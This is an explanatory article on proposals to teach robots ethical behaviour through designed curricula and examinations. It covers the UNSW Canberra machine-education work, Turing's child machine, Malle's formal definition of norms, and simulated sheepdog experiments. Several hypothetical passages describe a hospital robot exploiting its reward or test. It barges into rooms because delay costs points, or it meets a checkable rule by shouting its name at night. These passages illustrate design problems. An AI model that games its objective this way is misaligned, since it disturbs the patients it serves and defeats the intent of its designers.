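# Classroom-style training for teaching robots ethical and trustworthy behaviour

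## What does it mean to train a robot as in a classroom?

Classroom-style training is a proposed way to teach robots ethical and trustworthy behaviour. People would design a course for the robot, with a curriculum, lessons, a teacher who explains and corrects, and examinations it must pass before it may work with people. This differs from writing every rule into the robot's program or leaving it to absorb its behaviour from a mass of data. The robot is the pupil; robots that teach children are a separate subject.

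The phrase comes from *Back to school*, an August 2021 announcement in which UNSW Canberra, a campus of the University of New South Wales, said that classroom-style learning "could become the norm for programming ethical, trustworthy robots". The announcement publicised *A model of symbiomemesis*, a paper by researchers there and at the University of Canberra. In it, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2021) argued that before artificial agents can work in partnership with people, they need both machine education, which means designing the machine's whole course of learning, and two-way communication between human and machine. They coined "symbiomemesis" for the stable working relationship that should result.

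According to UNSW, the researchers would break the tasks they want a machine to do into sets and subsets of skills, much as a university does when planning a course. The machine would work through this curriculum, though not in an actual classroom, and take tests. Passing would qualify it to work alongside experts in the field. The curriculum would cover the skills of the job as well as what the announcement calls the building blocks for understanding ethics, moral values, safety and trust.

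Hussein Abbass, the lead author, called machine education "possibly our only practically sound hope" for ethical and reliable AI. His co-author Sondoss Elsawah complained that machine learning had so far meant "data in, data out" and left users facing a black box. These are large claims for a proposal. The paper offered a formal model of how the partnership could work, and the announcement contains no trial of a robot that had taken such a course.

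### Turing's child machine

The idea is much older than the phrase. In the paper that introduced the imitation game (a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation), Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a quicker method than directly writing a program as rich as an adult mind. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they never threw anything away.

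The child machine would start out like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The work therefore has two parts, the child program and its education, and the experimenter has to adjust both. The experimenter teaches one machine, observes how well it learns, then tries another to see whether it does better.

Turing doubted that rewards and punishments could do all the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". So the teacher needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.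 This ignorance is a large part of the difficulty in training a robot that carries drugs around a hospital ward.

After Turing, researchers worked mostly on how machines learn and rather little on how to educate them. *On educating machine learners* (Leu and Tang, 2019) dates the explicit study of machine education to 2009, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way of ordering training examples so that a neural network would learn faster. The paper describes education as the inverse of learning: the learning mechanism is given, and the aim is to find the training that gets the best out of it.

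Leu and Tang also call the school analogy "forced", because it suggests that today's machines can learn as people do, when human pupils arrive with the memory, senses and body that make lifelong learning possible. They keep the analogy because people grasp it at once. In their survey, two years before the Canberra announcement, they found very few studies of education for trustworthy AI. Those studies typically concerned training data that an adversary had tampered with, rather than how to teach a machine to behave towards people.

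### How a machine learns

Suppose that a hospital wants an assistant robot to carry medicine to patients. The robot must learn, among other things, when it may enter a patient's room. (Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, draw many of their examples from a robot of this kind.)

One way to teach a robot is supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers. Nurses might mark several thousand pictures of doorways "enter" or "wait" to create a training set. A learning program then adjusts the numbers inside a model to match the nurses' answers as closely as possible, usually with a small penalty that keeps those numbers from growing large. After that, the model can label doorways that no nurse has marked. It will probably do well on doorways that resemble those in the training set, but its performance on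 others is much harder to predict.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the right answers and uses a score. Researchers commonly describe the learner's world as a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients:

- the states the robot can be in, such as standing outside a closed door with a tray of medicine;
- the actions open to it, such as knocking, waiting or going in;
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
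- a reward function, which puts a number on each of these steps.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The learner searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the medicine and loses 1 point for every minute of delay. Knocking and waiting a minute for an answer would leave it with 9 points instead of 10, so it walks straight in. An engineer could add a penalty for entering unannounced, but with a half-point penalty, walking in would still score 9.5. A 5-point penalty would make the robot knock, but it would also knock and wait when the patient has collapsed on the floor, unless somebody had thought to score that case as well.

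Malle and colleagues write that for a robot of this kind, "the end entirely justifies the means", because its reward depends on the state it reaches. Good manners along the way count only if a designer assigns them a numerical value, and that value has to be right relative to all the others.

Reinforcement learning also tends to proceed by trial and error, so it matters where the errors happen. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, do not want robots to learn which actions are appropriate by experimenting among real people. A simulated world would be safer, although they suspect that building one may be as difficult as building the norms into the robot from the start. The need for a safe place to make mistakes is probably the best practical argument for some sort of classroom, where a robot can open the wrong door without disturbing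 anyone.

### What counts as a norm

The examples so far have relied on a loose sense of what the robot ought to do. Bertram Malle's group at Brown University has a more exact definition. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context within a given community. Two conditions must hold. Enough members of the community demand of one another that they follow the instruction, and enough of them do in fact follow it. In symbols:

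N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The last column below applies the definition to the hospital, again with invented values.

| Symbol | What it stands for | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| S | the community | staff and patients of one ward |
| C | the context | a patient's room with the door closed |
| A | the action | entering without knocking |
| D_f | the deontic operator D with its force f: whether people demand or forbid the action, and how strongly | −0.8 |
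| P | prevalence: how far the community actually obeys | 0.9 |

Logicians use "deontic" to describe matters of duty and permission. Malle and colleagues suggest a scale on which −1 is the strongest prohibition, 0 is permission and +1 is the strongest prescription. A robot that is unsure of f or P can hold a range of values instead of one value.

The definition of a norm excludes widespread preferences and values. Many people take milk in coffee, as Malle and colleagues observe, but nobody insists that others do, so it is only a widespread preference. Queueing at the counter is a norm because people both do it and expect it of everyone else. Honesty is a value, an ideal that many different actions can serve, and it is not tied to any particular action or context. On the ward, respect for privacy is a value, and "knock before entering a closed room" is one of the norms that serve it. A robot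 can follow this norm as stated, but before it could act on the value, someone would have to work out what privacy requires in each situation.

These distinctions matter most if the robot learns by watching. Malle and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is governed by a norm. A robot that just counted behaviours would find that both are common and miss this difference.

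Demand and prevalence can also differ. When a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep demanding behaviour that fewer of them still practise. On a hospital ward, for example, everyone might agree that staff must knock, even though half the staff have stopped. A robot that copied them would enter without knocking about half the time, and everyone would be right to complain.

Including force in the definition helps when norms conflict. Suppose the robot hears a patient fall behind a closed door. A moderate prohibition (do not enter unannounced) then conflicts with a strong prescription (help someone who has fallen). If the robot has a force for each norm, it can break the weaker one to follow the stronger, but with only "must" and "must not" it has no basis for choosing.

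Context matters at least as much. Malle and colleagues imagine a robot that starts with the rule of being quiet in a patient's room. Later it learns to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it delivers medication. These two instructions apply to narrower contexts than the first, which resolves the apparent contradiction. How the robot should enter a room likewise depends on whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor. Much of teaching a robot norms is therefore teaching it to recognise which situation it is in.

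### Trust, trustworthiness and understanding

The Canberra announcement promised trustworthy robots and also named lack of trust as a barrier to persuading people to accept AI in health care, manufacturing and vehicles. Trust and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) treats trust as the user's belief that a system will be helpful and safe in a given situation. Trustworthiness is roughly whether the system merits that belief. The paper calls trust "calibrated" when the two match.

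People's trust in a robot can change without any change in how trustworthy it is, and the reverse is also true. A nurse may rely on a robot that enters rooms at the wrong moments because she has not yet seen it do so, while another nurse may refuse to use a robot that has never made a mistake. A certificate from a robot school would almost certainly raise trust, but a friendly face or a well-written press release can do so just as easily. Whether the certificate should raise trust depends on how well the examination measures what the robot will do on the ward.

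Leu and Tang want an educated machine to learn when to trust others as well as how to deserve trust. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) had already framed the subject as an interaction between two parties, human or machine, each with some autonomy. If a visitor in the corridor tells the hospital robot to go in, for example, the robot has to judge whether a visitor's word is enough.

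A robot may also obey a norm without grasping it. For example, a robot may never disturb a patient simply because its wheels cannot cross the threshold. According to Malle and colleagues, an agent represents a norm only if it knows that people in the community follow the instruction and demand it of one another. It fully complies with the norm only if it follows the instruction for those reasons.

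This is why Malle and colleagues criticise the learning methods of the time. A robot that learns from rewards, or from watching people, learns to act in line with a pattern. It can express only that an action scores best in a given situation, and the reason for the score might be a norm, a habit or physical convenience. It also cannot recognise a conflict between norms, because it has no norms to compare. They do mention some algorithms that extract explicit norms from observed behaviour, so they do not consider the problem unsolvable.

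On an ordinary day, a hospital manager could fairly reply that the patient only cares whether the robot knocks. That reply is inadequate when the robot does something surprising and a nurse asks why, or when two norms conflict and staff need to know which one the robot will drop. The criticism also dates from 2019, and a robot that runs on a language model can at least state a rule, though the stated rule may not govern what it does.

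### What to teach, how to store it, how to check it

Whoever runs such a classroom has to decide what to teach. Malle and colleagues point out that a full specification of a community's norms may be too cumbersome to write, and that learning by observation alone misleads. So people have to select the norms for the ward and arrange them, together with the practical skills, into a course.

The robot has to store what it learns in a form that can guide its actions. Turing imagined a machine that held "Everything that teacher says is true" among its established facts. When the teacher told it to do its homework, it would infer the order and start work. People can inspect a norm stored this way. The norm can instead be built into a reward function or a policy, where grades and corrections can shape it but nobody can read it directly.

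The hardest part may be checking what the robot has learnt. Turing remarked that learnt processes "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result", and an examination can test only some of the situations that a robot will meet. Suppose that the hospital robot knocked at every closed door in its lessons. It may have learnt to respect patients' privacy, or only to knock at doors. The examiner cannot tell which until the robot meets a case where privacy matters but there is no door, such as a bed behind a curtain.

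## How is a curriculum for a machine designed?

A curriculum designer has to decide whether the robot's examination will include a bed behind a curtain, and which lessons should prepare the robot for it. In *Machine Education*, Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues (2020) tried to turn such decisions into a formal procedure. The paper came out a year before the Canberra announcement, shares three authors with the symbiomemesis paper, and contains much of the detail that a press release leaves out.

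### From intent to syllabus

The procedure starts with a user, U, who wants an artificial student, T, to perform a task, K. The task is supposed to fulfil the user's intent, I. For example, a hospital might set the task "deliver medicine on this ward" with an intent that includes leaving patients in peace.

A curriculum designer turns the intent and the task into a set of skills, S, for the student to develop, and a set of goals, G, which are concrete measures of whether it has developed them. From these the designer works out a syllabus:

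Y = (L, LP, FA, SA)

L is the set of lessons and LP the lesson plan. FA stands for the formative assessments, the tests during teaching that help the teacher adjust it. SA stands for the summative assessments, the tests at the end that decide whether the student qualifies. The whole curriculum is then:

C = (T, K, S, G, Y)

Abbass and colleagues use "machine education" to mean designing a curriculum and choosing a teacher, which may be a person or a program. "Machine teaching" is the narrower job of selecting and delivering the syllabus.

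The curriculum includes the student, so if the hospital buys a different robot, it needs a different curriculum, even if every lesson stays the same. Leu and Tang similarly concluded from their survey that no single education framework will fit all machine learners, because they differ so much in how they learn and in what body they have, if any.

The definition also requires the student to achieve every goal in G. A robot that delivers each dose on time but barges in therefore fails, whereas under a reward function its speed could make up for its bad manners. This requirement applies only to the assessment, so the student may still train on a score that trades one goal off against another.

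The designer gets from intent to curriculum in three steps, where ∧ means "and" and each arrow means that the designer derives the right-hand side from the left:

1. (I ∧ K) → (S ∧ G)
2. (S ∧ G) → Y
3. (S ∧ G ∧ Y) → C

Abbass and colleagues develop the first two and leave the third to future work. The hard part of the third is presumably making the pieces fit one another and one particular student, since C itself only lists things the designer already has.

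The designer makes most of the ethical decisions in Step 1. The intent I does not appear in C, so after that step the designer works from skills and goals alone, and the assessments measure only the goals. If the hospital wanted patients left in peace and the designer wrote down "knocks at closed doors", every later step could go perfectly and the robot could still disturb patients by rolling through curtains.

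### Who writes the goals?

For Step 1, Abbass and colleagues recommend participatory modelling, in which the people who know a problem build a model of it together. They agree on its scope, design the process, build the model, check it against feedback and repeat the cycle to bring out what each of them takes for granted. For example, a nurse might insist that the robot never startle anyone, and a pharmacist that no dose be late. To build one model together, they would have to agree on how long a dose can be delayed.

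The Canberra researchers developed this part of the programme further in *Towards a systematic educational framework for human-machine teaming* (McCall, Hussein and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that experts in a field should focus on communicating what they know to the machine and worry less about the computing, using the example of livestock farmers teaching a system that guides a flock of sheep. For *Anticipating curriculum and course design for human–AI collaboration*, McCall (2025) worked with 15 specialists in this kind of shepherding and 11 livestock farming practitioners. McCall used interviews and short written scenarios to develop design principles, course outlines, lesson plans and marking rubrics, but left implementing and validating them to future work.

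That is fair evidence that non-programmers can help write a course for a machine, but weaker evidence that they can help write one on ethics. Farmers will mostly agree on whether the sheep have reached the gate, whereas patients and staff can disagree about what counts as an intrusion, and a modelling workshop may record the disagreement without resolving it.

The group also drew on a method for designing human courses, Dick and Carey's model for systematic instructional design, which Abbass had already adapted to train an artificial sheepdog. It has ten steps:

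1. Identify the instructional goal.
2. Analyse what the instruction has to cover.
3. Identify what the learner can already do and what it is like.
4. Write performance objectives.
5. Develop criterion-referenced assessments, which compare the learner with a fixed standard rather than with other learners.
6. Develop the instructional strategy.
7. Develop or select the instruction itself.
8. Develop and carry out formative evaluations.
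9. Revise the instruction.
10. Conduct the summative evaluation.

The designer writes the assessments (step 5) before choosing the lessons (step 7). This order is sensible when teaching people and probably more important when teaching machines, because a learning program fits whatever data it receives. If the examiner later draws the questions from the lesson material, a high mark means very little.

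### Controlling the pace

Abbass and colleagues propose managing the teaching with system dynamics, a method of modelling how quantities ("stocks") grow and shrink over time through movements in and out of them ("flows"). A skill is a stock that lessons increase and forgetting reduces.

In their diagram, a controller compares the student's current skill with a target and chooses lessons from a pool based on that gap and how fast the student learns. Once the student reaches the target for the first level of skill, the lessons start to build the next level. The diagram can also help the teacher see where a student is stuck.

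In an invented example, a hospital robot must score 90 out of 100 at deciding when to knock before it can move to the next level. Each week the controller draws enough lessons to close half the remaining gap to 90, but the robot also loses a tenth of the skill it started the week with, because training on other tasks overwrites it. The score climbs from 0 to 45, then to 63, then to about 70, and levels off at 75, where the weekly gain (half of 15) equals the weekly loss (a tenth of 75). The robot would never reach the next level with this routine, so the teacher has to add lessons or reduce the forgetting. This is obvious from a model that includes both learning and forgetting, but not from a list of lessons.

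Leu and Tang describe older ways of setting the order and pace of lessons. In curriculum learning, the teacher fixes an easy-to-hard order without accounting for the learner's progress. Self-paced learning chooses the next examples based on the learner's results, but it cannot use what the teacher already knows about the subject. A later method combines the two. The Canberra controller is broadly similar, in that people supply the lessons and the student's progress determines how quickly they are presented.

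### Machine learning in reverse

Supervised learning starts from a training set, Γ, and looks for the weights, w (the numbers inside the model), that fit it best. Deciding what a lesson should contain is the inverse problem, called machine teaching. The teacher starts from a model with known weights and looks for a training set, Γ̂, that would have produced an equivalent model.

Leu and Tang set out a fuller version, which Zhu published in 2015:

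minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η‖D‖₀ over D and θ̂

subject to θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ l(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here θ* is the model the teacher wants and θ̂ is the model the student learns from the data set D. The first term is the distance between them. The second is the number of examples in D multiplied by η, the penalty per example. The lower line is ordinary supervised learning by the student, where l is its error on each example and λ is the weight of the penalty on large parameter values. The teacher cannot set θ̂ directly and can only influence it by choosing D.

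Suppose the robot should wait at least 20 seconds before it knocks a second time. The learning program sets its boundary halfway between the longest wait marked "too short" and the shortest wait marked "long enough". A teacher who knows this needs only two examples: 19 seconds is too short and 21 seconds is long enough. A nurse who marked randomly chosen waits might need dozens to locate the boundary as precisely. But a lesson this short depends on the teacher being right about how the program learns. If the program actually sets its boundary at the shortest wait marked "long enough", the same two examples will teach it 21 seconds.

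Abbass and colleagues call their version of this saving "efficient machine teaching". The teacher minimises both the student's error and Cmpx(Γ̂), the complexity of the lesson data. Complexity can mean the number of records, their entropy (a measure of how unpredictable they are) or anything else the user chooses. Penalising complicated lessons in this way resembles the common machine learning practice of penalising complicated models. Abbass and colleagues caution that the smallest data set is not always the best, because repetition can help a learner and a person may find a longer set easier to understand.

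They then split the single data set into a series of chunks, Γ̂ₜ, one for each moment t. As the chunks accumulate, they should approach the full set Γ̂, and the student's weights should approach the desired weights. In the ordering method that Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, the designer already has all the data and gives the easier examples more weight at first. In the incremental version, however, a chunk need not come from the existing data. A teacher could invent a ward where half the doors are curtains to get the student to attend to the right thing.

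All of this assumes that the teacher already has the target model. Leu and Tang object to a related assumption, that the teacher must know how the student learns, and cite an evolutionary search that found a good training set without that knowledge. Even that search needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. This is easy for the 20-second rule, but nobody has the weights of a model that respects privacy, and if anyone did, copying them into the robot would be simpler than teaching it.

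People often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, a framework for teaching artificial learners by Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, lists this among the advantages of teaching over programming. That is true of teaching in the everyday sense, but someone who teaches that way is not solving the inverse problem, so the mathematics above is of limited use to a nurse training a robot. The mathematics helps most where the lesson has a known answer.

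### Lessons that carry a concept

An efficient data set could also be gibberish to a human reader. Abbass and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call semantic ordering: every chunk must have a meaning, and the order of the chunks must make sense. To supply the meanings, the designer writes an ontology, Ont, which is a structured list of concepts and the relations between them. Two formulas state the requirement:

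Semantic(Γ̂ₜ) ∈ Ont

Linked(Semantic(Γ̂ₜ)) = Ont

The first means that each lesson teaches a concept from the ontology, and the second means that the linked lessons cover the whole ontology. The training is intended to produce a student that can do the task, an account of how it learnt, and an interpretation of each of its modules.

Their worked example concerns swarms, groups of agents that coordinate their movements. Two numbers describe a swarm: the typical time between its visits to successive landmarks, and the typical distance between those landmarks. The ontology is tiny. It has the concept of swarming, to which it attaches speed and distance. Two rules define the kinds of swarming that the student has to learn:

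3 × Time + 5 × Distance ≥ 150

5 × Time + 2 × Distance ≥ 100

One small neural network learns the first rule from data made for that purpose, and another learns the second. The researchers then freeze both networks, so that further training cannot change them, and use a third lesson to combine what they have learnt. The two rules divide the possible swarms into four groups, which a few test points make clear:

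| Time | Distance | First sum | At least 150? | Second sum | At least 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 165 | yes | 85 | no |
| 30 | 5 | 115 | no | 160 | yes |
| 30 | 30 | 240 | yes | 210 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | no | 35 | no |

A student that learnt only the first rule would wrongly reject the second swarm in the table, and one that learnt only the second rule would wrongly reject the first swarm. The modular design makes such a fault easy to trace. If the finished student misjudges the swarm at (30, 5), a researcher can test the second network on its own to see whether the mistake arose there or in the combination. The example includes no comparison with an ordinary network trained on all the data at once, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that the method works better.

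Abbass and colleagues describe the first rule as covering slow swarming over medium ranges and the second as covering fast swarming over longer distances. These names seem to be the wrong way round, unless they refer to something other than speed. The swarm at (5, 30) covers a long distance in a short time but satisfies only the "slow" rule, while the swarm at (30, 5) takes a long time to cover a short distance but satisfies only the "fast" rule. The pattern is not limited to these two points. The two boundary lines cross at a time of about 10.5 and a distance of about 23.7, and any swarm that satisfies only the first rule is faster than any swarm that satisfies only the second.

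This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect what the networks learn, because the inequalities are the same whatever they are called. But it exposes a weakness in semantic ordering. A module's meaning is a label that a person attached to the lesson, and neither formula includes a check that the label fits what the network learnt, so a network trained in a lesson called "privacy" may have learnt about doors instead.

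### A syllabus for the hospital robot

No one has published a syllabus of this kind for the hospital robot, so the following one is an illustration. Its ontology contains enclosed spaces, announcements and emergencies, and the relation that an emergency overrides the duty to announce oneself.

| Lesson | Training material | Formative assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed spaces | images of doors, curtains and screens, open and closed | sort enclosures from another ward |
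| Announcements | simulated deliveries to patients who answer, refuse or stay silent | wait for an answer, and leave after a refusal |
| Emergencies | recordings of falls and cries for help, mixed with dropped trays and loud televisions | tell the two kinds apart |
| Combination | scenes that involve all three concepts | go straight in after a fall, but not for a television |

Each of the first three lessons would produce a module, which the engineers would freeze before the fourth lesson. If the robot kept mistaking television noise for cries for help, the controller would choose more emergency lessons and delay the combined one. The summative assessment might be 500 deliveries in a simulated ward. The robot would have to announce itself before at least 99% of ordinary entries and reach a fallen patient within ten seconds. Exceeding one target would not make up for missing the other.

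If the frozen emergency module passes on only "yes" or "no", the robot cannot learn in the fourth lesson to treat a faint thud differently from a scream. To prevent this, the designer would have to foresee that the combination needs a degree of certainty and have the module pass that on too.

The first lesson now covers the curtain, so a question about it no longer tests whether the robot has grasped anything beyond its lessons. A better question would be about nurses washing a patient in an open bay with no enclosure. This ontology has no concept for that case, so there is no lesson or test for it. But a nurse who read the list of concepts could notice the gap and add the missing one before the robot went near a patient, which she could not do with a million training images. This is probably the best thing about the ontology requirement, and it depends very little on the mathematics.

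### Where ethics comes in

Privacy is in that syllabus because someone chose to include it. The 2020 formalism has no separate symbol for ethics, so a designer would have to express it as ordinary skills, goals and concepts. A year later, in the symbiomemesis paper, Abbass and colleagues explicitly counted ethics, moral values and trust as part of the body of knowledge that AI needs for its social integration. They wrote that machine education embeds this knowledge "into the evolutionary design and learning of the AI".

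Read literally, that means the designers build some ethics into the system as they develop it, and the system learns some from its course. "Evolutionary" could refer to evolutionary algorithms, which Abbass has used to train machines, or just to gradual development. The goal is clearer. The paper refers to "logic-based symbiosis" with people, and UNSW to skills for "ethical reasoning", so the machine is evidently meant to reason about what it ought to do, as well as have good habits.

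A body of knowledge may not be enough for this. Bieger and colleagues divide what a learner can acquire into beliefs, skills and priorities. A robot could believe that people on this ward knock, and know how to knock, but still rank speed above knocking. Teaching it more facts about privacy would not help, because the fault lies in its priorities. Leu and Tang focus on priorities, arguing that education for trustworthy AI should give machines "training-induced value systems", which a machine extracts from exposure to the world and to other agents. They would not rule out hard constraints, but they would prefer the machine to behave well because of what it has learnt to value. Their approach directly addresses the case of a robot that knows the rule and ignores it. But it also gives the teacher less control, since the machine will extract its values from whatever it meets, including a ward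 where half the staff have stopped knocking.

The symbiomemesis paper draws on communication theory for its other pillar, the two-way exchange between human and machine. This exchange seems at least as important for ethics as the curriculum. If the ward gets a new kind of screen or a patient with unusual wishes after the course ends, the robot can keep learning by asking "does this count as a closed door?" and taking in the answer.

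*JSwarm* (2022), a later paper by researchers at the same two universities and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, presents a small language for such exchanges. They modelled it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language with only three primary verbs: do, go and come. So few verbs suit the paper's example, in which people direct an artificial shepherd as it moves a flock, but a nurse explaining why an open bay is sometimes private would need a richer language.

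### What a pupil brings to the lesson

Abbass and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with school has limits. In the 2020 paper, they name the gap between human and machine cognition as the primary challenge in carrying over ideas from human education. People can understand and act on ambiguous language at many levels of abstraction. Human teachers constantly rely on this, and can adapt a method to suit the class. For example, a student nurse who is told on her first day to respect patients' privacy will probably look away when a colleague washes someone in an open bay, though nobody has mentioned open bays. She can draw on some twenty years of being embarrassed and seeing other people embarrassed, while the robot has had only four lessons.

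The same gap appears in how the paper adapts human teaching methods. The paper borrows a seven-stage account of scaffolding, the practice of splitting a subject into chunks and ordering them so that each builds on the last. It formalises the first four stages, which cover the learner's prior experience, the choice of tasks, their order and the arrangement of participants. It postpones the other three, which cover systems of signs, supporting texts, and the pupil's awareness of language and of its own thinking, although a lesson in ethics would seem to need these most.

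Bieger and colleagues are more sceptical about borrowing from schools. They argue that theories of human teaching rest on assumptions that typically fail for AI, because possible artificial minds vary far more than human ones. For example, explaining something by analogy is useless if the learner cannot reason by analogy. They expect some ideas to carry over, such as the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that most learning happens on tasks just beyond the learner's present ability.

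Their framework has five parts: learners, task-environments (a task together with the world in which the learner performs it), training, testing and teaching. Training adds to the learner's knowledge, and testing collects information about the learner. The framework organises the subject for researchers but, unlike the Canberra model, gives no procedure for producing a syllabus. It deals more carefully than that model with what a test result means. A learner may do badly because it lacks the skill, misunderstood the instructions or did not care to do well. A schoolteacher can often find out which by talking to the pupil, but a robot's examiner has to design tests that separate these explanations. The tuple Y = (L, LP, FA, SA) provides a place for such tests but no guidance on how to write them.

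Abbass and colleagues address the cognitive gap by making the assessments formal. They argue that a machine's education can produce trustworthiness only if its tests are models that people can verify mathematically and logically. This works well in the swarm example because nobody can dispute whether 165 is at least 150. For the ward, the examiner might write, "the robot never enters an enclosed space unless it has announced itself in the past 30 seconds or there is an emergency." A program could check the record of every simulated delivery against that rule, so the examiner's mood would not affect the result.

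But a robot that shouts its name outside each room at three in the morning would meet the condition every time. Making the test checkable moves the ambiguity from the marking back to Step 1, where people chose the wording. This helps because staff and patients can read the condition and object to it before the robot starts work. However, a precisely worded test does not establish how far a pass would carry over to situations outside the test.

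## What have curriculum experiments with machines shown?

Abbass, his colleagues and their students have tried machine education on simulated sheepdogs and on simulated swarms of simple robots. The taught machines usually did better than the alternatives they were compared with, although the curriculum was not always the reason. None of these experiments taught the machines a moral norm or tested them on one.

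### A simulated sheepdog

In a shepherding experiment, an artificial dog has to bring a flock of artificial sheep to a goal. The sheep follow fixed rules that make them run from the dog, stay near their neighbours and avoid collisions. The dog cannot steer any sheep directly, and a clumsy approach scatters the flock.

Strömbom and colleagues published a hand-written rule for the dog in 2014, and most of the later work builds on it. If a sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the dog goes behind it and pushes it back ("collecting"). Otherwise the dog goes behind the whole flock and pushes it towards the goal ("driving").

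*Autonomous Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hussein, Petraki and colleagues, 2022) argues for teaching the dog even though a working rule exists, because such rules cope badly with change. It cites an earlier simulation in which an obstacle density of only 4% cut the success rate of a lone rule-following dog to zero. A fixed rule for entering hospital rooms could have the same weakness.

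### Teaching the skills separately

In *Machine Teaching in Hierarchical Genetic Reinforcement Learning*, Clayton and Abbass (2019) used Dick and Carey's ten steps to write a reward function. Their learner was a small neural network that received the relative positions of the dog, the flock, the furthest sheep and the goal, and produced a direction and a speed. An evolutionary algorithm tested 50 networks at a time and bred new ones from the best for 250 generations.

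Clayton and Abbass divided shepherding into collecting and driving, then divided these into smaller skills until they could measure each one with a formula. While collecting, for example, the dog gained points for approaching the right spot behind a stray and lost twice as many for moving the same distance away. It also lost points for disturbing the sheep before it was in position.

The dog succeeded 90% of the time when it learnt only collecting and 80% when it learnt only driving. When it learnt both at once, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 20% for a dog trained on a reward function the researchers had designed by intuition. If the two skills had been independent, the expected success rate for both together would have been about 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Clayton and Abbass suspect that the skills interfered with each other and the combined task gave the algorithm too many possibilities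 to search.

The gap between 50% and 20% may also be less reliable than it looks. The researchers describe ten simulations for each behaviour, and if the percentages come from those, the gap is five successes against two. They also revised the designed rewards whenever early runs went wrong, but mention no such revision of the intuitive one. In any case, they compared two ways of scoring a dog, so their results are little evidence about teaching through lessons.

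*Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum Design* (Gee and Abbass, 2019) used a method closer to classroom teaching. Gee played 480 rounds of a shepherding game, steering the dog with a mouse, to produce about 200,000 samples for supervised learning. In the easier driving lesson, the dog started directly behind a tight flock; in the harder one, it could start anywhere. The collecting lessons progressed from a single stray to a scattered flock. One network learnt from the driving lessons and another from the collecting lessons, while each dog used for comparison had a single network that learnt from games covering the whole task.

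The dog with the curriculum succeeded in 32% of 100 test games. A rival with the same total number of hidden nodes (the units between a network's inputs and outputs) and about as many samples succeeded in 7%. Another rival, with twice the samples, succeeded in 22%, which was not significantly different from the curriculum dog's rate (p = 0.11). On average, the curriculum dog also kept its flock tighter and brought it closer to the goal, but neither difference was statistically significant.

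A bigger problem with the comparison is that Gee and Abbass wrote Strömbom's rule for switching between collecting and driving into the curriculum dog's program, whereas the programs it was compared with had to learn from examples when to switch. The better result could therefore come from the lessons, from splitting the job between two networks, or from the built-in rule.

### Does the order of the lessons matter?

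Neither of the 2019 experiments compared one order of lessons with another. The belief that easy lessons should come first goes back at least to 1993, when Jeffrey Elman argued that a neural network learns a complex language better if it starts small. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues introduced an ordering method that reduced both errors and training time.

Later evidence was less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained image classifiers on examples in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. On standard data sets, random order did about as well as the other two. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the data contained many errors.

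Those programs used supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer regardless of the order. A reinforcement learner may get no useful information until it first succeeds, so the choice of early lessons can determine whether it learns at all.

In a 2022 experiment, Hussein and colleagues first taught a dog to push one sheep to a target. The dog lost 0.06 points for every time step and gained 15 points on success, and each attempt lasted at most 250 steps. A failed attempt therefore always scored −15 (250 × 0.06), whether the dog pushed the sheep almost to the target or ran the other way.

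In the curriculum version, the sheep started no more than one unit from the edge of the target area, in a field 60 units wide. Whenever the dog succeeded in more than 80% of its last 30 attempts, the program increased the permitted starting distances by 0.3 units. Fifteen dogs trained with this curriculum and fifteen trained with random starting positions throughout, all for 10,000 attempts. The dogs without the curriculum succeeded so rarely that they learnt nothing. The dogs with it succeeded in 91.3% of 1,500 test scenarios that had no limit on the starting distances.

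This is the strongest evidence in the programme for ordering lessons. The two groups had the same learning algorithm and the same number of attempts, but only one of them learned.

The next lesson, by contrast, did not help. Hussein and colleagues gave a second learning program the trained pushing skill and had it choose between collecting and driving. Half of the dogs played 500 practice games with 15 sheep in a small field before moving to a field sixteen times as large with 50 sheep. The others started in the large field. The dogs that had the easy lesson succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the others, which also learnt slightly faster. Both groups took about 1,710 steps.

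Hussein and colleagues found that in the small field, where the goal was always near, a dog did best by driving each cluster of sheep straight there, and it hardly ever collected. In the large field, about 60% of a successful dog's choices in the first fifth of a game were to collect, so a dog trained in the small field had to drop the habit it had learned there.

The same thing could happen on a hospital ward. Suppose a designer simplifies the first lessons by giving every patient a single room. The robot learns to enter, say the patient's name and announce the medicine, which is helpful there. If it did the same in a room with four beds, it would tell three strangers what the patient takes. The simplified lessons left out the other patients, who are the reason for the norm of keeping this information private.

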